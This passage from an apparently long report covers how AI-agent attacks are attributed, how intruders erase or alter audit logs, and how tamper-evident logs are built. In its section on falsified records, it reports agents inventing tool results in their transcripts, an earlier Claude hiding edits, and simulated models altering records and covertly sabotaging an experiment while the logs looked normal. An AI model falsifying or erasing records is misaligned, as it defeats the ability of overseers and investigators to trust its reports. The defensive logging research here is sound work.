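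The same programs store login information in files. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) warns that these files may contain account identifiers and the tokens that keep a user signed in. An investigator who finds an identifier can ask the AI company which customer it belongs to, which could connect the machine, the model and the account in one step. Someone who steals the tokens may be able to use the account.

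Researchers used session histories to trace a suspect in thefts from at least 14 companies. The attacker had copied his agents onto someone else's server. The server's owner discovered him, downloaded his entire working folder and gave it to the researchers, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The folder contained more than 1,000 sessions, which recorded his instructions, the tools the agents used and the model's written reasoning.

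The attacker had also asked Claude to help edit his CV, which gave his full name, location and education. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines, he confirmed his home network address to the agent. The folder let the researchers trace the break-ins almost directly to a person, who they believe is a young man in Addis Ababa.

Agents reveal their principals less often than such cases suggest, because researchers mostly see the histories of careless attackers. Researchers are unlikely to obtain the history of someone who runs his agents on a machine he controls and keeps personal material, such as job applications, elsewhere.

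A large volume of evidence can also be hard to attribute to individual agents. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents built on one another's work, so it may be impossible to say which agent caused a particular loss. This makes the agents' behaviour harder to understand, but it matters less for legal responsibility when one company runs them all.

### Linking online personas to people

AI can also help investigators connect a pseudonymous account with a person, as Hartley did by hand. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised what each user had written, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), named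 the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for 86. Of the names it gave, 90% were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The researchers then tested the agent on interviews in which scientists had described their work to an AI interviewer. Anthropic had published the transcripts after removing some identifying details. From 33 transcripts, the agent named 11 scientists. The researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not fully verify them.

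A further experiment tried to match Hacker News accounts to a fixed collection of LinkedIn profiles. A model extracted identifying details from each account, a search picked out the most similar profiles, and a model compared the best candidates. The system answered only if its confidence passed a threshold. With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, it identified 45.1% of the users, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models. On a harder task, linking Reddit users' accounts across different film forums, it identified only 2.8% at the same accuracy.

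Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who once linked their accounts to their real names are probably easier to identify than most. Criminals try harder to hide, and many have no public profile to find. Suppose police use the web-searching agent on 1,000 accounts, and only 100 belong to people it could find. If it identifies 67% of those people and gives a wrong name for 7.4% of all accounts, as in the Hacker News test, the police would get 67 right names and 74 wrong ones. At the stricter system's error rate, they would get about 45 right names and 5 wrong ones.

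Police can use such a match to decide whose payment records to request, but it is poor evidence on its own. It also requires that the suspect has written something revealing, and a suspect who lets a model write his posts may reveal less. The technique also threatens innocent people, since a stalker could use it to find a victim. For this reason, the researchers did not publish their agent or its exact instructions.

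### Agent identifiers

Agent identifiers would also make attribution easier by creating better evidence in advance. They would work somewhat like car number plates. An agent would attach a code to its requests, websites would verify the code cryptographically, and a register would link it to the company or person responsible for the agent.

Thieves would leave the identifier off, and a website often cannot tell whether an unmarked request comes from an agent or a person. Identifiers would therefore help mainly when the agents of law-abiding principals cause harm, and they might fail even then. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached Hugging Face through somebody else's hijacked application, which would probably not have passed on an identifier.

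Websites could make identifiers more useful by requiring one before an agent opens an account or makes a large payment. But to enforce this, they would have to make anyone without an identifier prove that they are human. A permanent identifier would also let websites track what a person's agent does. The register could issue a different identifier for each website and reveal the owner only on a court order, but whoever ran the register could still track everyone. A criminal who steals an agent and its login files might also get a valid identifier.

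### Records kept by AI developers

Records kept by AI developers can help uncover attacks, as they did when Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign of September 2025. A developer can also compare the behaviour of many customers, whereas a victim usually sees only the commands that reach its own systems.

The same records contain the medical questions, business plans and private messages of ordinary customers. Deleting them after a few weeks protects these people, but a victim may not discover a break-in until after the records are gone. A developer could partly solve this by keeping only suspicious sessions for longer, but it would still lose evidence of attacks that looked harmless at the time.

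Stolen accounts can also mislead investigators. The Claude installation used in the thefts from 14 companies had previously belonged to a software developer, according to Help Net Security, so an investigator who relied on the account name might have suspected him first. The sessions, however, contained the attacker's own CV. An account holder's name is therefore weak evidence without the content of the sessions, the network addresses and the payments.

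If an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, no developer has records of its use. As these models improve, more attackers will be able to work without hosted models, and developers' records will cover a smaller share of serious attacks.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies could observe some attackers who use open-weight models, because the largest of these models need expensive processors, which most people rent. Even major cloud companies check little more than a customer's means of payment, although they ask businesses for registration details. They could require proof of identity from anyone who rents a large amount of computing power and, if the customer is a company, find out who really controls it.

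Criminals could try to evade identity checks by using forged documents, hired front men or legitimate customers' stolen accounts, or by going to a provider in a country without such rules. Honest customers would have to hand over identity documents that thieves might later steal from the cloud company. Limiting the checks to large customers would exempt most people, including small-scale attackers.

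The checks would still make a long campaign riskier. Someone who runs hundreds of agents for months needs a steady supply of accounts, payments and perhaps helpers, any of which could expose him. A single theft requires far less, and a thief who ran an open-weight model on his own computers, as McIntosh did in his search for Windows flaws, would not have to pass a cloud company's check.

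## Erasing and altering audit records

A thief who runs an open-weight model on his own computers still leaves traces on the victim's machines. Once his agent has administrator rights there, it can try to remove or change those traces.

Intruders may want to delay discovery, hide the extent of the damage, avoid being identified or weaken the evidence against them. If the agent that robbed Harrow removes the entries most likely to trigger an alert, the thief has more time to sell the contracts. If Harrow cannot tell which contracts he copied, it does not know which customers to warn. If the foreign address is missing, investigators cannot use it to find the rented server. Even if the police find the thief, his lawyer can argue that a log with signs of tampering does not prove who did what. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group, notes that removing such evidence can keep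 serious events from being reported and leave investigators without enough data to work out what happened.

### Five ways a record can fail

Records can also fail without tampering. The table lists five failures, with the access each requires, the trace it tends to leave and the independent record that would expose it.

| Failure | Access required | Usual trace | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
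| Nobody recorded the event | None if the owner never switched logging on; otherwise the right to switch it off | A silent period, sometimes preceded by an entry for the change of settings | Another system's record of the same activity, such as the firewall's |
| Someone deleted the entry | The right to change stored logs | A gap in the numbering, or a logout without a login | A copy that left the machine before the deletion |
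| Someone changed the entry | The right to change stored logs, and enough knowledge to write a plausible entry | A conflict with neighbouring entries | An earlier copy, compared line by line |
| The entry was false from the start | Control of the program that reports the event | Effects that do not match the entry | A record that a different system made independently |
| A true entry is buried among many others | Only the ability to cause many events, and often not even that | A burst of similar entries | A shorter record of the same events, such as the cloud provider's list of downloads |

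A backup copy of a log reveals deleted or altered entries, but not entries that were false when written, because the copy contains the same false information. Detecting those requires a separate observation of the event.

An accurate log entry can also mislead investigators if the intruder logged in with a stolen password, as at Harrow. This is much more common than tampering with logs. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a study by the security firm Sophos of 661 cases it handled between November 2024 and October 2025, found that 67% of the attacks began with a compromised identity, such as a guessed or stolen password.

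An intruder may not need to hide a log entry, because ordinary activity already produces so many entries that staff can miss it. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) says that investigators often found the evidence in the logs afterwards, but staff had to piece it together during the attack. Many of the organisations used 50 or more security products. If an intruder can steal data in less than an hour, a delay of a few hours in finding the evidence can matter as much as its deletion.

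Security staff often classify attackers' methods with ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The April 2026 version split the Defense Evasion category into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* explains that Stealth covers hiding malicious activity within legitimate behaviour, while Defense Impairment covers disabling or weakening defences. Switching off logging fits Defense Impairment.

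MITRE's *Indicator Removal* defines the technique of that name as deleting or modifying traces to remove evidence or hinder defences, so it covers both erasing and altering log entries. A newer wording in Glexia's *T1070* emphasises selective tampering, in which the intruder removes only what looks suspicious and leaves enough for the system to appear normal. MITRE's catalogue lists what attackers do, so it excludes cases where the owner never switched on logging.

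### Future entries and past entries

An intruder who controls a machine can falsify what it records from then on, but has to reach every copy of an earlier record to erase it. This helps defenders, because a machine often records the break-in before the intruder has the rights to tamper with its logs.

Suppose Harrow's document server records the malformed request at 02:03 and the agent gains an administrator's rights at 02:10. If the server forwards its log to a separate machine every hour on the hour, the agent has 50 minutes to delete the entry before the server sends it. If the server forwards each entry within seconds, a copy is out of the agent's reach almost seven minutes before the agent can delete the original. Hourly copying is a poor defence against an agent that can finish the theft within the hour, though it may have been adequate against a human intruder who took a day to explore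 the network.

Forwarding log entries quickly does not protect those sent after the agent took control of the server at 02:10. From then on, the agent could make the server send false entries, and the separate machine would store them like any others. Investigators therefore have good reason to trust the earlier entries more than the later ones, if they can establish when the agent took control.

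If two copies of a log disagree, investigators treat one as correct. This authoritative copy is usually the one the suspect could not have changed. If it is stored elsewhere, an intruder who edits the local log achieves little, and the mismatch shows that someone tampered with it. But an organisation that keeps only the local log has to treat it as authoritative, however easy it was to change.

A separate copy also offers less protection if the same credentials give access to both it and the original. If the technician's stolen password also worked on the machine that stores Harrow's forwarded logs, the agent could delete both copies. Cryptographic methods can make the deletion detectable, but they cannot restore an entry if no copy survives.

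### One deleted login

Suppose the agent also used the technician's password to log in to the document server at 02:31, so that it would have an ordinary way back in. It logged out at 02:52 and used the administrator's access it already had to delete the login entry.

The server's log would still show the technician's account logging out at 02:52, with no matching login. If the server numbers its log entries, one number would be missing. The server might also have recorded files the account opened before logging out. The agent could remove these traces too, since they are all on a machine it controls, but it would have to find every one.

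Harrow's firewall is a separate device. Its records would show a connection from the rented server lasting from 02:31 to 02:52. The cloud provider's records would show that someone at the same address had logged in as the technician at 02:14. If Harrow forwards its logs promptly, the separate copy would contain the deleted entry.

Without that copy, Harrow could still reconstruct most of what happened. The matching times connect the address in the firewall's records to the account in the logout record, though neither record contains both. ManageEngine's *What is indicator removal (T1070)?* similarly describes how investigators turn to central log collectors, computer memory and network records when an intruder has wiped the machine.

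The other records would still show that a login took place, but some details would be lost. Sophos' *It takes two* (2025) points out that the records of a remote login can include the name of the visitor's computer and its time zone. An unfamiliar computer name or a time zone several hours from Harrow's might have helped identify the thief.

An AI agent could be better than most people at selective deletion. It can read a long log in minutes, pick out the entries that refer to one session and check whether the remaining entries are consistent. But it needs the same access as a human intruder. To remove every trace of the 02:31 login, it would also have to break into the firewall, the cloud provider and the machine that holds the forwarded logs. If it had an independent 50% chance of breaking into each, it would get into all three only one time in eight. Each attempt could also create new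 log entries elsewhere.

### How often investigators find logs missing

Logs are often missing after real attacks. Sophos' *Cybercriminals Disabled or Wiped Out Logs in 82% of Attacks* (2023), which covers January 2022 to mid-2023, reports that logs were missing in nearly 42% of cases. Intruders had disabled or wiped them in 82% of those cases, or about 34% of all cases.

For 2024, Sophos found logs missing in 47% of 413 cases. Intruders had cleared them in 17%, they were simply unavailable in 20%, and in 7% the organisation had not kept them long enough. (These appear to be shares of all cases, since they add up to nearly 47%.)

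The fall from 34% to 17% does not show that intruders had become less interested in logs. The earlier figure includes logs that intruders disabled as well as those they wiped, and the 2024 cases include customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring. Logs were missing in 39% of these customers' cases, compared with 66% for organisations without such monitoring. The monitoring may have stopped some intruders before they reached the logs, and it would also have preserved more records.

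Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives much lower figures for deliberate log clearing. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that intruders had cleared Windows event logs in 4.6% of its 2025 investigations, disabled Windows event logging in 4.4% and altered file timestamps in 3.2%. Indicator Removal as a whole appeared in 24.8%, but the largest part of this was file deletion, at 15.5%, and the deleted files can include the intruder's own programs as well as the victim's records.

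The two firms' figures are hard to compare because Mandiant counts each technique separately, while Sophos records why logs were missing. The firms also have different clients. In the 2024 data, 84% of Sophos' cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, which may have kept fewer separate copies of their logs and protected them less well. Log clearing is probably common enough for investigators to expect it, but most intruders seem either not to try it or not to be caught doing it.

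Both firms probably miss some selective tampering, because an investigator who would notice an empty log at once may never notice a single missing line. Clearing a whole Windows log is especially easy to notice because, as Sophos notes, a common method adds a new entry recording that the log was cleared. The statistics are therefore better evidence about clearing whole logs than about selective tampering.

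Neglect can destroy evidence as effectively as deliberate erasure. Sophos found that cases in which logs were not kept long enough doubled in its most recent data, largely because some firewalls store only seven days of entries by default, and some only 24 hours. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in suspected espionage cases. A firewall with a seven-day limit would have overwritten its record of the break-in long before most of the suspected espionage was discovered.

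Missing records can leave investigators unable to tell what attackers did. Sophos confirmed data theft in about 50% of cases involving ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. In another 4%, investigators could not tell whether data had been stolen, mostly because they lacked firewall logs. They also could not determine how intruders had obtained the passwords behind 42% of all the attacks. Those organisations could change the passwords, but they could not be sure that the new ones would not leak in the same way.

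### Falsified records in AI incidents and tests

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, found falsified tool records in about 7% of the agent transcripts they examined. All the cases they noticed were small tests, though they warn that more extensive falsification might have been harder to detect.

These entries were false from the start, so an extra copy of the transcript would not have exposed them. The investigators could recognise many of them because the transcripts also contained the preparations and the agents' written reasoning. They found no case of an agent successfully altering a past entry during the period they studied, which ended on 13 July. Some agents realised that they could delete logs on their own machines, but that those logs were not the authoritative copy.

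Developers' reports contain a few similar cases. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that earlier versions sometimes tried to hide what they had done. One edited files without permission and kept its edits out of the files' change history. Anthropic did not see equally severe attempts at deception in the final version. In a separate review of cybersecurity incidents that its models caused, however, Anthropic found that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions".

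Agents may also alter records because their principal asks them to. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 worked for the fictional founder of a failing company. The founder asked it to remove a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself from a spreadsheet. It did so, but then refused to rewrite the board's minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment. The spreadsheet was only a local copy, and the company's lawyer planned to recalculate the figures from bank statements, which the model had not changed.

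In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly made part of it ineffective. The logs showed a normal, successful run, and the model admitted the change only when the fictional project leader asked specific questions. It interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Of the other eleven models, one did so once in 20 runs and the rest never did in 200 runs. The researchers had searched for situations that would provoke such behaviour, so these figures do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

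The cases are good evidence that agents sometimes try to falsify records, whether or not they were told to, and that they can partly succeed when they produce the records themselves or can edit them. The cases do not show that an agent can permanently erase a record that someone else holds. To show that, investigators would need evidence that the record once existed outside the agent's control and that the agent removed every copy.

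The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because a complete erasure might leave nothing to find. Testers could check for such erasure in a cyber range by keeping a hidden copy of the logs, giving the agents a reason to remove the visible ones, and comparing the two afterwards. They could then repeat the test with the logs forwarded to a separate, well-protected machine to see whether agents can also erase records that they do not control at the start.

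## Records built to reveal tampering

Testers can find out what an agent erased by comparing its log with a hidden copy, but the copy must be complete and out of the agent's reach. A cryptographic check can show whether anyone has altered a log of any size, and it requires only a few dozen bytes stored where the intruder cannot change them. A log that can be checked this way is tamper-evident, meaning that people can detect later changes but not necessarily prevent them.

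The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns any input, from a single word to a whole disk, into a short code of fixed length, often 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same code, or hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to its input, or to find two inputs with the same hash. Harrow, the fictional freight company, could put the hash of yesterday's log in a safe, compute it again next year and check that the two match. This works for a finished log, but an active log's hash changes with every new event.

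### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), m(i))

Here m(i) is entry number *i*, h(i) is its hash, H is the hash function, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Since h(i−1) depends on all the earlier entries, the latest hash depends on the whole log.

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Suppose Harrow's document server records how many files the technician's account opened in each of four sessions, and the starting hash, h(0), is 0. The agent later changes the second entry from 45 to 4 to hide how much it read.

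| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after tampering | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 29 | 4 | 88 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 30 | 07 | 30 | 98 |

If the agent changes only the entry, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 88 where the log has 29. If the agent also replaces the 29 with 88, the third hash no longer fits. To hide the change, the agent has to recompute every later hash, which takes only a moment because the function is public. The new chain is consistent but ends in 98 instead of 07. Only someone who saved the original 07, or another original hash from the second entry onwards, will notice the change.

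With the toy function, the agent could hide its change by also changing the third entry to 95, which brings the third hash back to 11 and leaves the final hash at 07. A real hash function must prevent this. With a sound 32-byte function, finding a different input that gives a particular hash would take around 2<sup>256</sup> guesses, far more than any computer could make.

How well a chain reveals tampering therefore depends on how its later values are kept. Haber and Stornetta (1991) designed procedures to prove when someone had created or last changed a digital document, and to stop a user from back-dating it even with the help of the company that time-stamped it. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the firm Surety has used their ideas since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the New York Times. To rewrite an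 old entry unnoticed, Surety would have to replace the newspaper in every library that keeps it.

In *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, the computer scientist Mike Just showed how colluding participants could attack Haber and Stornetta's scheme. He warned that a protocol can fail even if its underlying algorithms are secure.

### Forward integrity

If a company like Harrow publishes a hash once a day, an intruder could rewrite every entry written since the last hash. Forward integrity protects the entries written between that hash and the break-in.

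The server and a separate machine, the verifier, start with the same secret key. For each entry, the server uses the key to compute an authentication tag, a short code that nobody can produce without the key. If the key stayed the same, an intruder could find it on the server and make valid tags for any entries he liked. So the server replaces the key after each entry,

k(i+1) = H(k(i))

and erases the old one. Suppose the agent takes control after entry 419. It finds k(420) and can compute every later key, so it can forge everything from entry 420 onwards. To forge entry 419, it would need k(419), and it cannot work back from a hash to its input. The verifier still has k(1), from which it can derive all the keys and check all the tags.

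Deleting entries does not help the agent much either. If it removes entries 410 to 419 and continues the log, the next entry needs a tag made with k(410), which no longer exists on the server. The agent could end the log at entry 409 to make it look as if the server crashed. But if the server writes a routine entry every minute, the verifier will notice that the entries have stopped.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method of this kind that needs little computation and also stops an intruder from reading entries made before the takeover. Selective deletion is then harder, because the intruder cannot tell which entries are incriminating. With forward integrity, the agent that took control of Harrow's server at 02:10 could not have altered the 02:03 record of its malformed request without detection, even if the server had not yet sent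 a copy elsewhere.

The method works only if the server erases its old keys. A backup of the whole machine may contain one, and an intruder who finds the backup can forge every entry from that point on. The verifier can also forge entries because it knows all the keys. If Harrow ran the verifier itself, the thief's lawyer could argue that the company had written the evidence. Digital signatures avoid this problem. The server signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with a public key that cannot produce signatures. But signing takes more computing time, and the server must also replace its signing keys to prevent an intruder from forging old signatures.

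### Merkle trees

To prove that one entry belongs to a hash chain, the log's keeper may have to supply much of the chain. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate that such a proof could take 800 MB for a log of 80 million events, compared with 3 KB in their prototype.

The prototype uses a Merkle tree. The log server hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. A log of 1,048,576 entries, or 2<sup>20</sup>, takes 20 rounds of pairing. To prove that the log includes an entry, the server supplies the entry and 20 hashes, one to combine with at each round. Whoever checks the proof uses these to recompute the root and compares the result with the root they already have. At 32 bytes each, the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the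 proof.

An inclusion proof covers one version of the log. The server could still alter an old entry and issue a new root for the altered log, so auditors also need to know that each version continues the previous one. In Crosby and Wallach's example, an auditor holds the root of a log with three events and a later root of the same log with seven. The server sends five hashes: one for events 1 and 2 together, one each for events 3 and 4, one for events 5 and 6 together, and one for event 7. The auditor can compute the old root from the hashes that cover events 1 to 3, and the new root from all five. If both match the roots the auditor holds, the first three events are the same in both versions, and the auditor has confirmed this without reading them.

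### Witnesses

A dishonest log server could keep two histories, showing Harrow's managers a log that contains a suspicious login and Harrow's insurer one that does not. Each history would have a valid root and valid proofs, so neither reader would notice anything wrong unless they compared roots.

Independent witnesses can make this comparison. A witness stores the last root it saw and requires a consistency proof before it signs the next one. Readers accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, two conflicting roots need six signatures in total, so one dishonest witness who signs both could be enough to deceive readers. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both roots, but two offline witnesses can then halt the log.

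Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is honest and that users immediately pass the roots they receive to auditors. The log server can then be completely untrustworthy, because it has to prove what it did. Organisations that distrust one another can also serve as one another's witnesses. Maniatis and Baker (2002), in *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement*, proposed linking the histories of these organisations' services, so that no service needs the trust of all the others.

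Certificate Transparency is the best-known use of these ideas. A browser uses a certificate to check a bank's identity, so a criminal with a fraudulent certificate could impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs so that the bank can notice one it never ordered. Nordberg (2014) notes in *Auditable logs?* that Certificate Transparency uses the kind of tree that Crosby and Wallach describe.

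Checking that everyone sees the same log proved harder than building the tree. Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* that browsers still had no way to do this, partly for privacy reasons. For example, a browser that asks an outsider about a certificate may reveal which website its user is visiting. The researchers proposed a gossip protocol, in which participants pass on the roots they have seen. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) still found existing gossip protocols unsuited to near-term deployment.

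A company's internal log has far fewer readers, so the problem is easier. Harrow could send each root to its insurer and its accountants. At one root every ten minutes, each would receive less than 5 KB a day, and the roots would not reveal the log's contents.

### The time between two published values

Suppose Harrow's server publishes one root at 02:00 and the next at 02:10, and the agent takes control at 02:07, three minutes earlier than it actually did. The agent can rewrite every entry since 02:00, including the malformed request at 02:03 that shows how it got in. It can then compute a new tree and publish a false root at 02:10. Every witness will accept the false root because it is consistent with the one from 02:00.

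If a break-in is equally likely at any moment, an intruder can rewrite an average of five minutes of entries when signed values are ten minutes apart, and half a second when they are one second apart. Crosby and Wallach's design produces a new signed value after every event, but the event is still unprotected until that value leaves the machine.

Forward integrity also covers the same gap, because the agent lacks the keys for entries made before 02:07. The agent can still destroy those entries, and the verifier could then detect that they were missing but not recover their contents. Sending each entry to another machine within seconds preserves the contents too.

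### Write-once storage and separate administration

Write-once storage accepts new data but prevents anyone from changing or deleting it until a set period ends. It therefore preserves the contents of an entry, which a hash cannot do. If the storage fails or someone gets around it, a hash held elsewhere will reveal the loss.

The protection depends on who can override the rule. Many products enforce it with software on ordinary disks, and someone with full control of that software, or physical access to the disks, may be able to get around it. Crosby and Wallach point out that "write only" appliances are secure only if they operate correctly, which outsiders have to take on trust.

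For the same reason, the people who run the document server should not also run the log storage. Harrow could give the storage its own accounts, let the server add entries but not delete them, and require two people to approve any change to the retention period. An intruder would then have to compromise people or machines that were not involved in the original break-in. A small company may not have enough staff for this, but it can pay an outside provider to hold the copy.

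### Logging AI agents

An AI agent's transcript needs the same protection as a server's log, with the added problem that the agent can often write to the machine on which it works. If the program that records its actions runs there too, a capable agent may be able to alter the record or the recorder. A safer design puts the recorder outside the sandbox, between the model and its tools. The recorder saves each command before passing it on and each result before the model sees it. It adds both to a hash chain or tree and sends the latest hash to a witness.

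Agents that work together need linked records. When one agent starts another, the recorder can store the first hash of the new agent's transcript in the first agent's transcript. It can also store the hash of every message in both the sender's and the recipient's transcripts. Investigators could then detect a message missing from one transcript by finding its hash in the other. This would help in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board.

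The cryptography would add little to the cost. Crosby and Wallach measured 1,750 events per second on a single processor core in 2009, including a signature for each event, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. At the slower speed, logging the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed from four and a half days of the attack would have taken about ten seconds of computing, and the hashes would have taken up about 560 KB. Storing the full transcripts, moving the recorder out of the agents' reach and paying someone to check the records would cost much more.

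Witnesses would also make an AI company's own account more credible. After an incident, the company holds the transcripts and has an interest in what they show. If it had sent a root to outsiders every few minutes, it could not later rewrite a transcript without them noticing. It could also give a court one session with an inclusion proof and keep other customers' sessions private. Each entry should contain a random number. Otherwise, an outsider who received the hash of a short entry in a proof could guess the entry and check the guess by hashing it.

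Crosby and Wallach's design lets a server delete old transcripts, as privacy requires, while still revealing unauthorised deletions. The log's users agree on a rule in advance, such as deleting ordinary sessions after 30 days and keeping flagged ones for a year. The server can then delete the expired entries and prove that it has removed nothing else.

### False entries, missing events and compromised recorders

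A tamper-evident log protects false entries as well as true ones. Some of the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack falsified tool results in their own transcripts. A recorder outside the sandbox would have stopped an agent from inserting an invented result directly. But an agent that controlled the machine could have made a real tool return a false result, which the recorder would then have preserved. A network gateway's record of what the machine sent could show that the result was false.

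Omissions are harder to notice than deletions, because an event that never reached the recorder leaves no gap in the numbering. Crosby and Wallach propose that each program that submits an event request proof that the log contains it. This catches a log server that drops events, but not an agent that acts through an unmonitored route. The owner can reduce this risk by blocking every route to the outside that bypasses the recorder.

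Forward integrity does not protect entries written after an intruder takes over the recorder, and investigators may not know when that happened. If they can establish only that it was between 01:00 and 03:00, they can rely on the entries before 01:00, but the two hours that interest them most remain doubtful. A second recorder on another system would help narrow the interval, because the two records should start to differ soon after the takeover.

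All these methods also assume that the cryptography is sound. If an intruder could find two inputs with the same hash, he could prepare two versions of an entry and later swap one for the other. If he could forge the log server's signature, he could sign a false root without breaking into the server.

### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI systems were finding new attacks on cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected a system in use. Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) reports that the HAWK attack reduced the security of one version of the scheme from a target of 128 bits to at most 108. That version is about a million times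 easier to attack than intended, but attacking it is still far from practical. Cryptographers often call such a scheme broken because it offers less security than its designers promised.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies had reported them to the US government. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public and are not publishing their methods. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, after a briefing from the US National Security Agency (NSA), confirmed that the discovery was new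 and valid.

The companies did not name the affected algorithms or mention signatures, hash functions or logs. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the statement whether anyone could now forge a signed log, or how difficult forging one would be.

Experts have tried to infer more from guidance the NSA published three days earlier, which tells operators of sensitive government systems to find and replace certain algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) notes that the list includes the common 256-bit elliptic curves, which underlie many signatures, but not RSA, an older method. He concludes that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin draws a similar conclusion and suggests that AI has made no progress against RSA.

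Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced. The NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and RSA with long keys, so the list might look the same without any new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, also note that the NSA does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened. A more direct but second-hand report comes from Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. According to Soghoian, Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken, perhaps only in the cryptographers' sense. Together, these clues make a weakness in the smaller curves more likely than not, but they are little help in judging whether anyone can exploit it in practice.

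If signatures based on these curves became forgeable, the effect would depend on how a log uses them. A hash chain whose latest value is printed in a newspaper does not use signatures, and the changing keys of forward integrity can also rely on hashes alone. Aumasson argues that AI will not break symmetric cryptography, the broad family that includes hash functions, although his main evidence concerns AES. If a log relied only on the server's signature, anyone who could forge it could produce a false root and claim that it was years old. Witnesses would still help if they had kept their own copies of the roots, but if readers checked only the witnesses' signatures, an intruder could forge those too.

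The remedy for new entries is to switch to post-quantum signatures, which use different mathematics designed to resist future quantum computers. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to them by mid-2027. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 executive order set a 2031 deadline for switching signatures in the most important US government systems. Hurst warns that software given a new key remains exposed for as long as it also trusts the old one.

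Owners of old logs can hash the existing roots and signatures now, and have witnesses sign the result with a post-quantum key. This would show that the records existed before the new signature, but not that they were genuine when the owner submitted them. Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed exactly when they found the weaknesses, and Soghoian notes that the public does not know whether the NSA had found them first. A court that examines a log signed in 2025 therefore cannot be sure that forgery was impossible at the time, unless someone else has held a copy of its root since then.

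## How defenders use AI to find and repair flaws

Moving the internet to new cryptography will take years, because someone has to update every program and machine that uses the old kind. Ordinary software flaws pose the same problem on a smaller scale. AI has made them easier to find, but it has done much less to help people repair them and release and install the fixes faster.

### From discovery to installation

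Suppose an engineer at Harrow, the fictional freight company, had used an AI agent to find the flaw in the document server before the thief did. Harrow did not write that software, so the engineer would have to report the flaw to the people who maintain it and wait for a patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average. The other times in the table are invented.

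| Step | What AI speeds up | What still waits for people | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Reading code and testing guesses | Choosing what to search and paying for it | 0 |
| Confirmation | Triggering the flaw on a test copy | Deciding whether it matters in real use | 1 |
| Report | Writing up the evidence | A reviewer's time, then the maintainers' attention | 20 |
| Patch | Drafting a fix | Choosing a fix that suits the rest of the program | 14 |
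| Testing | Writing and running tests | Judging behaviour that no test covers | 5 |
| Release | Adapting the fix to older versions | Deciding when to publish | 10 |
| Installation | Finding the affected machines | Approving the interruption to work | 30 |

If AI wrote the patch in an hour, the total would fall from 80 days to about 66. Halving both the delay before the maintainers read the report and the time to install the patch would save 25 days, without any improvement in AI.

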